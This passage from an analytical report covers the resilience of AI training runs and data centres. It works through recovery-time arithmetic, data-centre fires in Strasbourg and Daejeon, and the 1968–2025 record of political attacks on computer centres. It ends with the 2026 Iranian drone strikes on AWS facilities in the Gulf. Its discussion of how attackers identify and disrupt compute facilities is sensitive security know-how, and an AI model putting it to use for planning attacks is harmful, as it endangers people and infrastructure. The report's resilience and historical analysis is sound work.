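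R depends partly on who controls the replacement machines. *MoFa* leaves out queueing time because it treats pre-training as the high-priority job on its cluster. Smaller developers may not have that priority. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes language models with 2 to 40 billion parameters, says that once the developers' new cluster opened to other users, every restarted job had to wait until enough machines were free.

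The cases below use invented numbers. In each, the run has 60 days of work left when it loses a facility.

| Case | Calculation | Days to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run loses one of four equal sites | 60 ÷ 0.75 | 80 | 20 days |
| The same, but the developer replaces half the lost capacity by displacing other jobs | 60 ÷ 0.875 | About 69 | About 9 days |
| The run loses its only site, and the developer needs 30 days to find a substitute half the size | 30 + 60 ÷ 0.5 | 150 | 90 days |
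| The same, but no checkpoint survives and the run had already done 30 days of work | 30 + 90 ÷ 0.5 | 210 | 150 days |

The first two cases leave out L and R, which might add only hours if the software can continue without the missing site. They also assume that speed falls in proportion to the number of accelerators. The third case leaves out L because a recent checkpoint exists elsewhere.

A run spread over four sites has four places where something can go wrong, but losing one delays it much less than losing its only site would. In these examples, the single-site run loses 90 days and the four-site run loses 20. Most of the difference comes from the time spent finding a substitute and from the substitute's small size, so a developer with a second large cluster of its own would lose far less time than in the third case.

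A developer can also switch clusters partway through. Suppose the half-size substitute starts work on day 30 and a full-size cluster becomes available on day 90. By then the substitute has done 30 of the 60 days of work that were left on day 30, so the full-size cluster can finish the run by day 120 instead of day 150.

The developer might even accept a somewhat weaker model to keep to its schedule. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of building those models, pre-training ended with a stage called annealing, in which the adjustments to the parameters shrink to zero. A developer could presumably start that stage early, from whatever checkpoint it has, and release the model on the planned date. The formula gives the delay in finishing the model the developer originally wanted.

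### Who gives up the machines

In the second case, the developer replaces half the lost capacity with accelerators taken from other users' work. If each of the four sites had 10,000 accelerators, the developer would take 5,000 for about 69 days, or roughly 343,000 accelerator-days. The run would finish about 11 days sooner than it would without them.

Under rules like Meta's, the lowest-priority jobs lose their machines first. Many of these may be the developer's own experiments, including some that prepare the next model, so the project may later lose part of the time that the run saves now. In a public cloud, the machines may come from other tenants, most likely those who pay less for capacity that the provider can withdraw. If the developer takes accelerators from inference, its users wait longer for answers or face lower usage limits.

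*LOCAL* (2026) measured this conflict on a single GPU that both served users and trained a model. Before training began, 95% of users' requests waited less than about 1.4 seconds for their turn. During training, that 95th-percentile wait rose to 4.1 seconds. Letting users' requests interrupt the training reduced it to 2.7 seconds, but the GPU then completed 21.6% fewer training steps per hour. A company with many data centres has more ways to spread the load, but spare accelerators are so scarce that a large run can seldom recover without displacing other work.

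### The interruptions in Llama 3's training

Losing machines is routine in most large training runs. Meta published a record of interruptions for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on about 16,000 GPUs. Over 54 days, the run stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of those interruptions, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

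A single faulty GPU could force the whole job to restart. Even so, the run spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. The average interruption therefore cost less than 17 minutes:

54 days × 24 hours × 10% ÷ 466 ≈ 0.28 hours

Software handled nearly all of the restarts, and only three interruptions needed significant manual work.

Training runs had long been interrupted this often relative to their size. The 2024 survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* cites more than 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 GPUs. *TrainMover* reports an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a Meta job on 1,024 GPUs.

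Recovery has improved since Llama 3. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the Chinese company ByteDance achieved 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Its cluster was smaller than Meta's, so the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. Decoupled DiLoCo goes further in principle, since its other learners continue while one recovers, but its high goodput at very large scale comes from simulation.

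These records are good evidence that a developer can resume a run quickly after losing a few machines, but weak evidence about losing a building. After an ordinary fault, the network, the stored checkpoints and nearly all the accelerators are still usable, so the developer only needs to repair or replace the faulty part. If every accelerator is lost at once, the software has no hardware to restart on.

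### Two data-centre fires

Fires have destroyed whole rooms and buildings, although the best-documented ones affected ordinary computing. On 10 March 2021, a fire destroyed one of the French cloud company OVHcloud's four data centres in Strasbourg and damaged another, Claims Journal (2021) reported that day. The company shut down the other two. It later wrote off a second building, according to TechRadar's *OVH has had to can a second data centre following fire*.

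Some customers lost data permanently, generally because they had no copy elsewhere. Paying for backups did not always help. Data Center Dynamics' *ovhcloud may have taken risks with fire suppression and wooden construction* quotes OVHcloud's chairman, Octave Klaba, as saying that backups for one service were in another room of the same data centre, and that both rooms were destroyed. The company later announced free backups for all its clients.

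Moving the work was largely up to the customers. On the day of the fire, OVHcloud told its clients, including the French government and the Centre Pompidou, to activate their own disaster recovery plans. Customers with a recent copy of their data and rented machines in another city could restart there, but the rest had to wait. According to Data Center Dynamics' *clearing the smoke when fire strikes*, some services took weeks to return, compared with an average of 17.5 hours for a set of other reported data-centre fires and false alarms. Customers in the buildings that didn't burn also had to wait, because those buildings needed safety inspections, cleaning and a restart in stages, according to BTW Media's *the ovhcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation*.

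The South Korean government had a similar experience on 26 September 2025, when a fire broke out at a data centre in Daejeon run by its National Information Resources Service. Officials first counted 647 suspended government systems and later raised the number to 709. The fire destroyed 96 of them. Another 551 had no direct damage, but the government had shut down the servers they ran on and had to restart them in sequence (Han, 2025, *Systems coming back online as Daejeon fire recovery process continues*).

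The government planned to move the 96 destroyed systems to its branch in Daegu. This was one reason it raised its estimate for full recovery from two weeks to at least four, according to a Yonhap news agency report in Sakshi Post's *91 online govt services restored after data centre fire in S. Korea*. After four days, 91 systems were back. By 12 October, 260 were back, including 30 of the 40 most essential ones. Most of the rest returned by mid-November, and the last came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire, according to an interior ministry statement covered by Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구*.

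Jennings-Trace (2025) reported in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* that more than 850 terabytes of data with no backup were permanently lost. Much of the attention went to G-Drive, a storage service shared by government offices. ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다"…정부, KT·삼성SDS·NHN '3축' 앞세워 개편 나서나* (2026) reported that G-Drive's servers and backup equipment were in the same space and that copying to a remote site had not worked properly.

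A state audit later put the damage at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times the data centre's estimate of 59.7 billion. The audit's figure includes social costs, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Much of the cost of losing a shared facility therefore falls on people who depend on its services, and the owner's first estimate may leave it out.

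A fire can affect tenants of the same building very differently, as a smaller one in Delhi showed in June 2026. The operator said the damage was largely confined to one hall and that it was moving customers' workloads to other capacity where possible. One customer, Matrix Cellular, told Reuters it might have lost more than 20 years of business data, according to Business Today's *Delhi data centre fire raises fears of data loss, disrupts cloud services*.

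### How a frontier run would differ

The 95 days in Daejeon can't be used directly as R in the formula, because a training run is in some ways easier to recover than a government's computer systems. A run has one state to restore, while Daejeon had 709 systems with different owners and uses. In the earlier migration example, the state of a trillion-parameter run was 14 terabytes, less than a sixtieth of what the South Korean government lost. A large developer can keep copies of that state in several regions for a small fraction of the run's cost.

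Finding replacement machines is harder. South Korean officials could restore the most important services first, whereas a large synchronised run needs most of its accelerators at once. OVHcloud's customers could look for ordinary servers at many competitors, but a developer that loses one of the world's largest clusters may have no comparable one to move to, even with a perfect checkpoint.

The closest real case came in October 2026, when Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company that trains its own AI models. Yandex later said that it had restored 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud. The remaining 2.84% could not be recovered because equipment was damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило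 восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that by early December Yandex had restored 99.99% of access to files on Disk, its file-storage service.

Yandex also has three supercomputers for training language models. On 26 October it said that all three were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer locations. They would resume training once they were back online, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). So they were still offline 19 days after the first strike, and any run that depended on them was on hold even though its accelerators had survived. This account comes from Yandex, which had good reason to reassure its customers and investors. The machines are also much smaller than a leading American developer's clusters, which nobody could move to another building in a few weeks.

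Whatever happened to the runs, the project continued. At the end of October, Yandex withdrew its 2026 financial forecasts because of the attacks but said it would continue to develop its own foundation models, according to CNews' *Минус 5%. «Яндекс» сократил штат за счет поддержки, разметки данных и логистики* (2026). It planned no increase in capital spending, because it had invested in reserve capacity and equipment earlier in the year.

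## Political attacks on computer centres from the 1960s to 2025

Militants and at least one government have deliberately attacked computer centres since the late 1960s, whereas the fires in Strasbourg and Daejeon had no political purpose. For some of these attacks, records show what the attackers thought the machines were doing, which can be compared with what the machines actually did.

This section covers politically motivated physical attacks on computing facilities, and advanced plots to carry them out. It excludes hacking and the 2020 bombing outside a telephone company's building in Nashville, for which the FBI found no political motive. It also excludes the arson that blacked out part of Berlin in September 2025. The arsonists wanted to hit a technology park, according to an anonymous letter, but they damaged the electricity supply rather than a computer centre. The strikes on Amazon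 data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 fall outside the period covered.

Most of the information below about universities comes from *Computer Center Sabotage, 1968–1971* (Larson, 2023), a history that draws heavily on newspapers and computing magazines of the time. *Computer Sites* (Campbell, 1988), an article for security managers, covers Italy. *Shift Toward Information Warfare Across the Conflict Spectrum* (Littleton, 1995), a thesis chapter, covers Belgium and part of what happened in France. A dash in the table means that the information is not in these works.

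| Place and date | Attackers and stated reason | What they believed about the machines | What the machines did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1969 | Students; a university's handling of a racism complaint | The university needed them and wouldn't risk a police raid | Payroll, accounts, scheduling, research, teaching | Police raid; computers destroyed; about $2 million in damage |
| Fresno, 1970 | Students; a college's refusal to rehire most of its ethnic studies staff | – | – | One computer destroyed, valued at $1 million |
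| New York, May 1970 | About 150 students; bail for jailed Black Panthers | The university would pay to get the computer back | Work for a mathematics institute | No ransom; computer saved |
| Madison, August 1970 | Four men; military research during the Vietnam War | The target helped the US Army fight the war | Army-funded mathematics, in a building shared with physicists | One dead, four injured; target barely damaged |
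| Italy, 1976–1978 | Red Brigades; – | – | – | At least ten computer centres bombed |
| France, 1980–1983 | CLODO; surveillance and control by computer | Computers were tools for controlling people | Several kinds of work, including local government administration | Up to 30 million francs in damage from one attack; nobody killed |
| Belgium, 1984 | Communist Combatant Cells; hostility to NATO and American business | – | – | Three companies bombed |
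| Virginia, 2021 (plot) | One man; to bring down a ruling "oligarchy" | The FBI and CIA used them, and much of the internet depended on them | Cloud services for many customers | Arrest before any attack; ten years in prison |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Russia; the invasion of Ukraine | Presumably that they served the government | Government data and services | Missile strike; the government moved its data abroad |

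### Computers as hostages

In the late 1960s a university's main computer was usually a single, very expensive machine in a room that many people on campus could find. Larson counts at least 27 attacks and takeovers at North American universities between 1968 and 1971. In 17 of them, students occupied a computer centre or forced it to stop work. The other ten were attempts to destroy equipment, though some, such as a bombing at the University of Miami, did negligible damage.

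Larson argues, convincingly for the cases he reconstructs, that the students who attacked computers usually had a grievance about something other than technology, such as the treatment of Black students or military research. They often chose the computer because the administration cared about it. Larson is disputing the view of many commentators, who took the attackers for modern Luddites, after the English workers who broke textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. Zbigniew Brzezinski, a political scientist and presidential adviser, thought the most militant students were lashing out at a technological society that had no use for them.

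The best example is the occupation at Sir George Williams University in Montreal. In April 1968, six West Indian students accused a biology professor of deliberately giving Black students lower grades. The university ignored the complaint for seven months and then set up a hearing committee. A group of Black students disputed the committee's membership and planned to occupy the administrative offices. But on 28 January 1969 the student newspaper published the minutes of a private meeting about security, at which administrators had suggested putting a plain-clothes constable in the computer centre because the equipment was so valuable. The next morning the students occupied the computer centre instead.

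The occupiers had a good idea of what the computer was for. The university used it for payroll, accounts and scheduling as well as research and teaching, and by one estimate spent $1,000 an hour to rent and run it. For two weeks the occupiers looked after it, checking the temperature and humidity of the machine room and making people sign in. They also expected to be safe near it, because they thought the administration would never send police near anything so expensive.

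They had some reason to think so. Students had recently occupied computer centres at Northwestern, Santa Barbara, Brandeis and Pittsburgh, and all four occupations had ended with major concessions and no damage or arrests. In Montreal, however, riot police raided the building on 11 February. Students smashed the computers during the struggle, and a fire broke out.

New York University faced a similar demand in May 1970, when about 150 students took over its Courant Institute and asked for $100,000 in bail money for a group of Black Panthers awaiting trial. In a flyer, the students called the institute's computer a "tool of oppression" and said that the university would pay only if it felt a real threat, which they meant to create by holding the computer. The computer had cost at least $2 million, but it belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency that leased it to the institute.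 The students were therefore threatening the university with the loss of another organisation's property. The university didn't pay, and the students left after two days. Two mathematicians then found a burning fuse in the machine room and put it out in time.

People who take a computer hostage need to know who values it, but not what it is computing. Some campus protesters, however, wanted to stop particular work. Students at Stony Brook occupied the computer centre when they discovered a proposal for a $400,000 Defense Department contract. At the University of Maryland, students picketed the centre and tried to get in after learning that the CIA was funding computer vision research there. Both groups knew about specific projects and their sponsors, which they could hardly have learned by looking at the buildings.

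### Sterling Hall

The bombers of Sterling Hall, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also had a particular project in mind. Early on 24 August 1970, four young men set off a large bomb outside the building. They wanted to destroy the Army Mathematics Research Center, a US Army-funded centre on several of the upper floors. According to Larson, the centre was helping with a surveillance programme for the war in Vietnam.

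The bombers had fairly good information about the centre. The student newspaper, where two of the four men worked, had published the centre's quarterly reports to the Army. But the building also housed the physics department, and the explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist with three young children, who was working through the night in a basement laboratory. His research had no connection with the Army centre (Erickson, 2020, *A somber remembrance marks the 50th anniversary of the Sterling Hall bombing*).

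Four other people were injured, including a patient in the hospital across the street. A former nursing student recalled having to pick broken glass off patients in intensive care, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison news article. The university's 2017 history of its campus buildings puts the damage at about $2 million, mainly to four buildings.

Physics Today's *FBI renew hunt for University of Wisconsin bombing suspect* (2010) summarises a newspaper report that the bomb severely damaged the physics department but "barely affected" its target, the Army centre. Larson says that the explosion destroyed four computers but doesn't say whose they were, so both accounts may be right. The centre was still publishing mathematics under Army contracts a decade later.

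According to the Wisconsin Historical Society, courts sentenced Karleton Armstrong to 23 years in prison and two of the others to seven years each. The fourth man was still at large fifty years after the bombing. In an earlier attack, Armstrong had bombed the university's primate research centre, mistaking it for the state headquarters of the military draft.

### Armed groups in Europe

In Europe, organised armed groups carried out several of the attacks. The Red Brigades were Italy's largest left-wing terrorist organisation, according to *Red Brigades*, a profile by Stanford University's research centre CISAC. Campbell says they bombed at least ten computer centres between 1976 and 1978. Littleton counts 27 attacks during the 1970s, but his count covers electronics, computer and weapons companies. The figures are compatible because some of those attacks may not have touched a computer.

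Neither writer lists the attacks, so it is hard to check what the Italian computers were used for or how long their owners took to recover. The attribution to the Red Brigades is also a little uncertain. Stanford CISAC describes a crowded movement in which most other left-wing groups were rivals or allies of the Red Brigades, and some had split off from them. Outsiders could easily have attributed another group's bombing to the Red Brigades because they were the best known.

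CLODO, a French group based around Toulouse, explained itself more fully in a 1980 statement that Littleton quotes. Its name stood for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers, and is also French slang for a homeless person. In the statement, the members described themselves as data-processing workers and called the computer the favourite tool of the dominant, used "to exploit, to put on file, to control, and to repress".

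The group attacked the offices of several computer companies in 1980, then claimed no attacks for two years. In January 1983 it bombed the computer centre of the prefecture, which represents the national government in the area around Toulouse. This attack caused the 30 million francs of damage. The target fitted the group's complaint reasonably well, because a prefecture does keep files on people.

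The next attack had much less to do with what the computers did. In October 1983 CLODO set fire to a computer room in Toulouse belonging to Sperry, an American company, to protest against the US invasion of Grenada. A slogan on the wall called Sperry an accomplice but didn't claim that the computers there had played any part in the invasion.

CLODO said the damage it did caused substantial delays, but described its actions mainly as propaganda. Littleton concludes that the attacks won no major political victory but made people more aware that European computers were vulnerable. The police never identified any of CLODO's members.

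### The claim of 600 attacks

These cases add up to a few dozen attacks, but Campbell's July 1988 article in the trade magazine *Security Management* gives a far larger number. According to its abstract, held in a US Department of Justice library, terrorists had by then "bombed and otherwise attacked over 600 computer facilities worldwide". The abstract gives no source or starting year for the count, and it doesn't define an attack or a computer facility.

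Its examples suggest a loose definition. One is the Belfast Cooperative Society, which politically motivated groups had attacked repeatedly. The society ran shops, and Belfast's shops were often bombed in those years, so the attackers may not have been targeting its computers. Another is an attack that stopped trains in Japan during the morning rush hour. This is almost certainly the November 1985 sabotage that Littleton describes, in which a radical group called the Middle Core Faction disrupted the journeys of 6.5 million commuters. The group damaged cables that served the railway's control computers but did not attack a computer centre, so the case would fail the test used here.

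It is also unclear whether the figure of 600 counts facilities or attacks. The abstract gives it as a number of facilities but reports that attackers returned to some of them. There must therefore have been more than 600 attacks if each facility was counted once, or fewer than 600 facilities if each attack was counted separately.

A rough sum shows how much of the total remains unexplained. Larson's study has 27 campus incidents, including the 17 occupations and shutdowns. Littleton's wide count for the Red Brigades adds another 27. CLODO carried out or attempted about ten attacks, and the Belgian group bombed three companies. Littleton also mentions a bomb at IBM's offices near New York in 1984, which a group opposed to apartheid in South Africa claimed. With the Japanese case, that makes

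27 + 27 + 10 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 69

or less than an eighth of 600, even though the sum includes peaceful occupations, attacks on weapons companies and a case with no computer centre in it. The remaining 530 or so may have happened. Plenty of countries are missing from the sum, and companies often prefer not to publicise an attack. But without a list or a definition nobody can check them.

Littleton gives another large figure from about the same time, writing that attacks on computers "were involved in 60% of conventional terrorist acts by 1989". He takes it from a magazine article on the growing threat of terrorism and doesn't explain what "involved" means. If, for illustration, terrorists committed only 500 acts a year worldwide, 60% would be 300, and two years would equal Campbell's total for all time. Either at least one of the figures is wrong or they measure very different things.

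Campbell's number is reasonable evidence that people in the security industry thought attacks on computers were common in 1988, but it is too poorly documented to use as a count, let alone to support a rate or a trend. Several dozen attacks and takeovers are on record up to the mid-1980s, and the true number was probably higher.

### A plot against a cloud data centre

The universities and companies in these older cases mostly ran their own computers. In 2021 Seth Pendley, a Texas man, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia whose machines served many cloud customers.

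Federal prosecutors said Pendley wanted to provoke a reaction that would bring down the "oligarchy" he believed was running the United States. He thought the FBI, the CIA and other agencies used the servers, and he told an informant that a successful attack could "kill off about 70% of the internet". The informant introduced him to an undercover FBI employee, who gave him fake explosives. Agents arrested him in April 2021. He pleaded guilty that June, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison in October.

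Pendley was right that American intelligence agencies used Amazon's cloud, but there is no public information on whether any of their work ran in the building he chose, and he gave no sign of having a way to find out. His 70% figure was badly wrong. Local officials and businesses have long claimed that about 70% of the world's internet traffic passes through northern Virginia, and Pendley may have applied this already doubtful figure for a whole area to one company's site. A successful attack would have stopped some services and could have killed people, but Amazon's availability zones are meant to fail independently, and most of the internet would have kept working.

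### Ukraine moves its data abroad

Russia's attack on Ukraine's government computers in 2022 is the only case in the table in which a state was the attacker. Ukrainian law had kept government data off public clouds, so the ministries relied on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law on 17 February, a week before the full-scale invasion.

In June 2022, Microsoft reported that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted the Ukrainian government's data centre, but didn't describe the damage. It said that within ten weeks Ukraine had moved many of the central government's most important operations and data to cloud data centres elsewhere in Europe. Amazon later said it had helped ministries, universities and companies move more than 10 petabytes of data, partly by copying it onto suitcase-sized storage devices.

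Both companies sell cloud services and had a commercial interest in telling this story, but Ukrainian officials have told it too, and the government clearly kept working. It remains uncertain how much of the data in the targeted building had already been copied when the missile arrived. If most of it had, the attackers correctly identified the building's purpose but overestimated how much still depended on it.

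### How often the attackers were wrong

Five of the nine rows of the table have enough evidence to judge whether the attackers understood what their target held. The students in Montreal and New York knew roughly what they had seized, and the Russian military correctly identified a government data centre. The Madison bombers knew that the Army centre was in Sterling Hall but gave too little thought to everyone else who worked there. Only Pendley was clearly mistaken about what his target held.

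That is a better record than one might expect from people whom commentators dismissed as irrational. Local knowledge probably explains much of it. The students used the buildings every day, and it was fairly obvious where a university with one big computer did its computing. Pendley was an outsider targeting a shared cloud, so his position was much closer to that of someone trying to locate a training run. But he was one man without the resources of an intelligence service, so his error is weak evidence of how well a state would do.

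The attackers knew what the buildings contained, but they were wrong about what would happen next. The Montreal students thought the police would stay away, the New York attackers thought the university would pay, and the Madison bombers thought the explosion would destroy the Army centre.

The European groups could hardly choose a wrong target, because they saw computers in general as instruments of repression and could attack almost any of them without checking what it did. The surviving record also overrepresents attackers who explained themselves in flyers, manifestos or court. Those who said nothing may have been better or worse informed about their targets.

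### How replaceable the work was

In the better-documented cases, the owners could usually replace the machines but not always the information. During the Montreal occupation, students threw records and punch cards (paper cards that stored programs and data) out of the ninth-floor windows. Larson quotes a computing specialist at another university who wrote in 1971 that the burnt hardware could "easily" be replaced, but the thousands of hours of programming on the cards could not. A developer that kept its only checkpoint beside the accelerators would have the same problem.

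Services and research programmes often survived attacks better than individual machines did. The Japanese railway had most of its damaged cables working again within 24 hours. The Army centre in Madison kept its mathematicians and funding, while the physicists downstairs, who weren't the target, lost a colleague and much of their department.

Ukraine had more data to protect than any of the earlier victims, but it could copy the data. Its ten petabytes were about 700 times the 14 terabytes needed to store the state of the trillion-parameter run in the earlier example. Several institutions moved their share during the war, though they needed a change in the law and outside help. A ministry that kept its only records in the targeted building could have lost them permanently, as South Korean offices did three years later when the fire in Daejeon destroyed G-Drive.

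## The strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf, March 2026

Amazon's customers in the Gulf had about a day between the start of the war and the first strike on the data centres hosting their workloads, whereas Ukraine's parliament had allowed government data to leave the country a week before the Russian invasion.

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with drones and missiles against Israel and several Gulf states. On 1 March some of the drones hit data centres belonging to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*.

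AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, and that the fire department had cut the power, according to a notice quoted by the news site 404 Media. The company did not mention drones until nearly 36 hours after it began reporting disruption, according to The Stack. It then said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and that a strike close to a third facility, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes damaged structures and disrupted the power supply, and that water used on the fires caused further damage in some cases.

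A later article on the Czech site Centrum.cz, *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, differs slightly from earlier accounts. It summarises an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, that describes the hit on the second UAE facility as indirect. Either way, two of the UAE region's three availability zones and one zone in Bahrain went offline. Halverson's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure* reports that the third UAE zone kept working, though the extra traffic strained it.

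According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called this the "first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider". Hyperscale providers are the few companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, says the strikes are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on any data centre in a conflict, but Russia's missile attack on the Ukrainian government's data centre in 2022 seems to be an earlier example. That data centre served a government, so the attack doesn't contradict the Uptime Institute's narrower claim.

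The customers known to have been affected were mostly civilian. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported disruption, as did the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, and Snowflake, which manages data for other businesses. Iran damaged three Amazon sites, and the outages were serious but had little effect outside the Gulf. Seth Pendley had expected to disable 70% of the internet by blowing up one Amazon site. An AWS failure in October 2025 that had nothing to do with war spread further, affecting much of the internet for about 15 hours, as Halverson recalls.

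### The recovery

On 2 March AWS expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections in Bahrain, according to a copy of its notices in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). It soon stopped giving such estimates. EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* reported that Amazon's main storage service was getting better at accepting new data but still couldn't reliably retrieve existing data.

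The war continued during the repairs. On 24 March drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region for the second time that month, according to a Reuters report cited in w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026). In April a second zone in the region failed and the whole region went offline. Centrum.cz gives these repeated interruptions as the main reason for the slow recovery. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route into the Gulf, also made heavy equipment slower and more expensive to bring in.

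At the end of April, Amazon said that restoring the UAE region would take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In September, the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 130 computing services still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored in each (in Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*).

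On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS acknowledged that some customers' data was permanently lost. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the loss covered all data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS was still working on the other two zones, including the one that had kept running in March.

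Amazon's wording was about data and resources, but Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that the company could not restart the sites themselves. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and would give another update on Bahrain in early 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that Bahrain and parts of the UAE region were still down in late October. By then the outage had lasted more than twice as long as the 95 days South Korea needed to restore its last government system after the Daejeon fire.

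### Did Iran know whose work it was hitting?

Nobody disputes that Iranian drones damaged Amazon's facilities. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. It is much less clear what Iran knew about the workloads running there.

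Iran's most specific claims concern the Bahrain site. The state-controlled Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted it "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. "Identify" may be a poor translation of a word closer to "expose", since the statement literally means that Iran attacked the site to find out what it did. According to Tom's Hardware, the IRGC said it chose the site because AWS hosted US military workloads there. AWS declined to comment on the claims.

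Amazon said the drone struck near its building. The building may still have been the target, because a drone can miss. But the drone could also have been meant for something else, since Bahrain hosts American forces and was under general attack. Iran had an obvious motive to claim a military purpose afterwards, whether or not it had one at the time, because that would make an attack on a commercial building easier to justify.

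The US military uses AWS, but none of these reports offers evidence that military work was running at the damaged sites. AWS has 39 regions worldwide. According to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, the military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, and possibly other systems. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that government workloads at two of the Pentagon's more restricted security levels stay in US-only facilities. He added that some contractors' data and non-operational data might have been affected. The military didn't disclose whether the strikes had disrupted its work, but it would have good reason to keep a disruption secret, so its silence is little evidence either way.

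There is even less evidence that the strikes hit a large AI training run. The *Wall Street Journal* describes the struck sites as cloud facilities and says that AI data centres tend to be far larger. Stargate UAE, the country's best-known AI project, was still under construction. Some customers may have been training small models in the two regions, as they might in any public cloud, but neither the published accounts nor Iran's stated reasons for the strikes mention a large run.

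Iran knew which company owned the buildings, which was public knowledge, but there is no good evidence that it knew which tenants it would hit. The known victims were mainly banks and businesses in countries that were not fighting Iran when the war began. This doesn't prove that Iran was mistaken, because a military customer would be the least likely to announce an outage, and Iran may have had intelligence that it didn't publish.

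Iran may also not have cared much about the tenants. In late March the IRGC published a list of 18 companies as potential targets, including large American technology companies and G42, the UAE's main AI company. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish countries that help AI and data companies he accuses of aiding military action against Iran. He warned governments, funds and firms against giving such companies money, land or energy. These threats single out companies for their alleged allegiance. An attacker who regards a whole company as an enemy doesn't need to know what runs in a particular building, and CLODO didn't need to know when it burned a Sperry computer room over the invasion of Grenada.

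On 21 July the IRGC claimed a further strike, saying that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) notes that nobody had independently verified this and that Bahrain, the United States and Amazon had not immediately commented. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* later reported the strike as a fact and only the destruction as a claim. Amazon said in September that several Bahrain zones had suffered damage, which could have come from a July strike or from the events of March and April.

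Iranian media called the July strike retaliation for an American attack on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power project, according to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026). That reason is also unrelated to Amazon's tenants. The Bahrain region had been offline since April, so if missiles did hit it, they could have interrupted very little running work, but they may have destroyed data Amazon hoped to recover.

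### Who got their work out

Many workloads left the damaged regions. Amazon said in September that most customers had restarted elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. The company has an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports its claim. Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored, according to Centrum.cz.

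But little of this happened automatically. AWS said in a notice of 2 March, copied by the outage tracker IsDown (2026), that some of its own services had shifted traffic away from the damaged Bahrain zone and were recovering. Machines and disks that customers rented there would take longer because the power was still off. AWS advised customers who needed to recover sooner to start replacements elsewhere or restore from snapshots (saved copies of a disk). Load balancing therefore worked more or less as intended for services with healthy machines in other zones, but a workload whose only data was on a disk in the damaged zone couldn't migrate until that disk was accessible again.

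What happened to customers depended mostly on where their data was and when they acted.

| Customer's situation | What it could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Able to rebuild in another region at once | Move and redirect its users | Careem recovered by the next day |
| In Bahrain, with data copied out before the region failed in April | Restart from the copy | Able to run elsewhere |
| In Bahrain, with no copy outside when the region failed | Nothing | Permanent loss |
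| Data only in the UAE zone that AWS couldn't recover | Copy whatever was still accessible | Permanent loss of the rest |
| Data only in the other two UAE zones | Copy what it could, or wait | AWS still working on recovery in September |
| Required to keep data in the UAE | Seek permission to move it abroad | The UAE allowed some organisations to do so |

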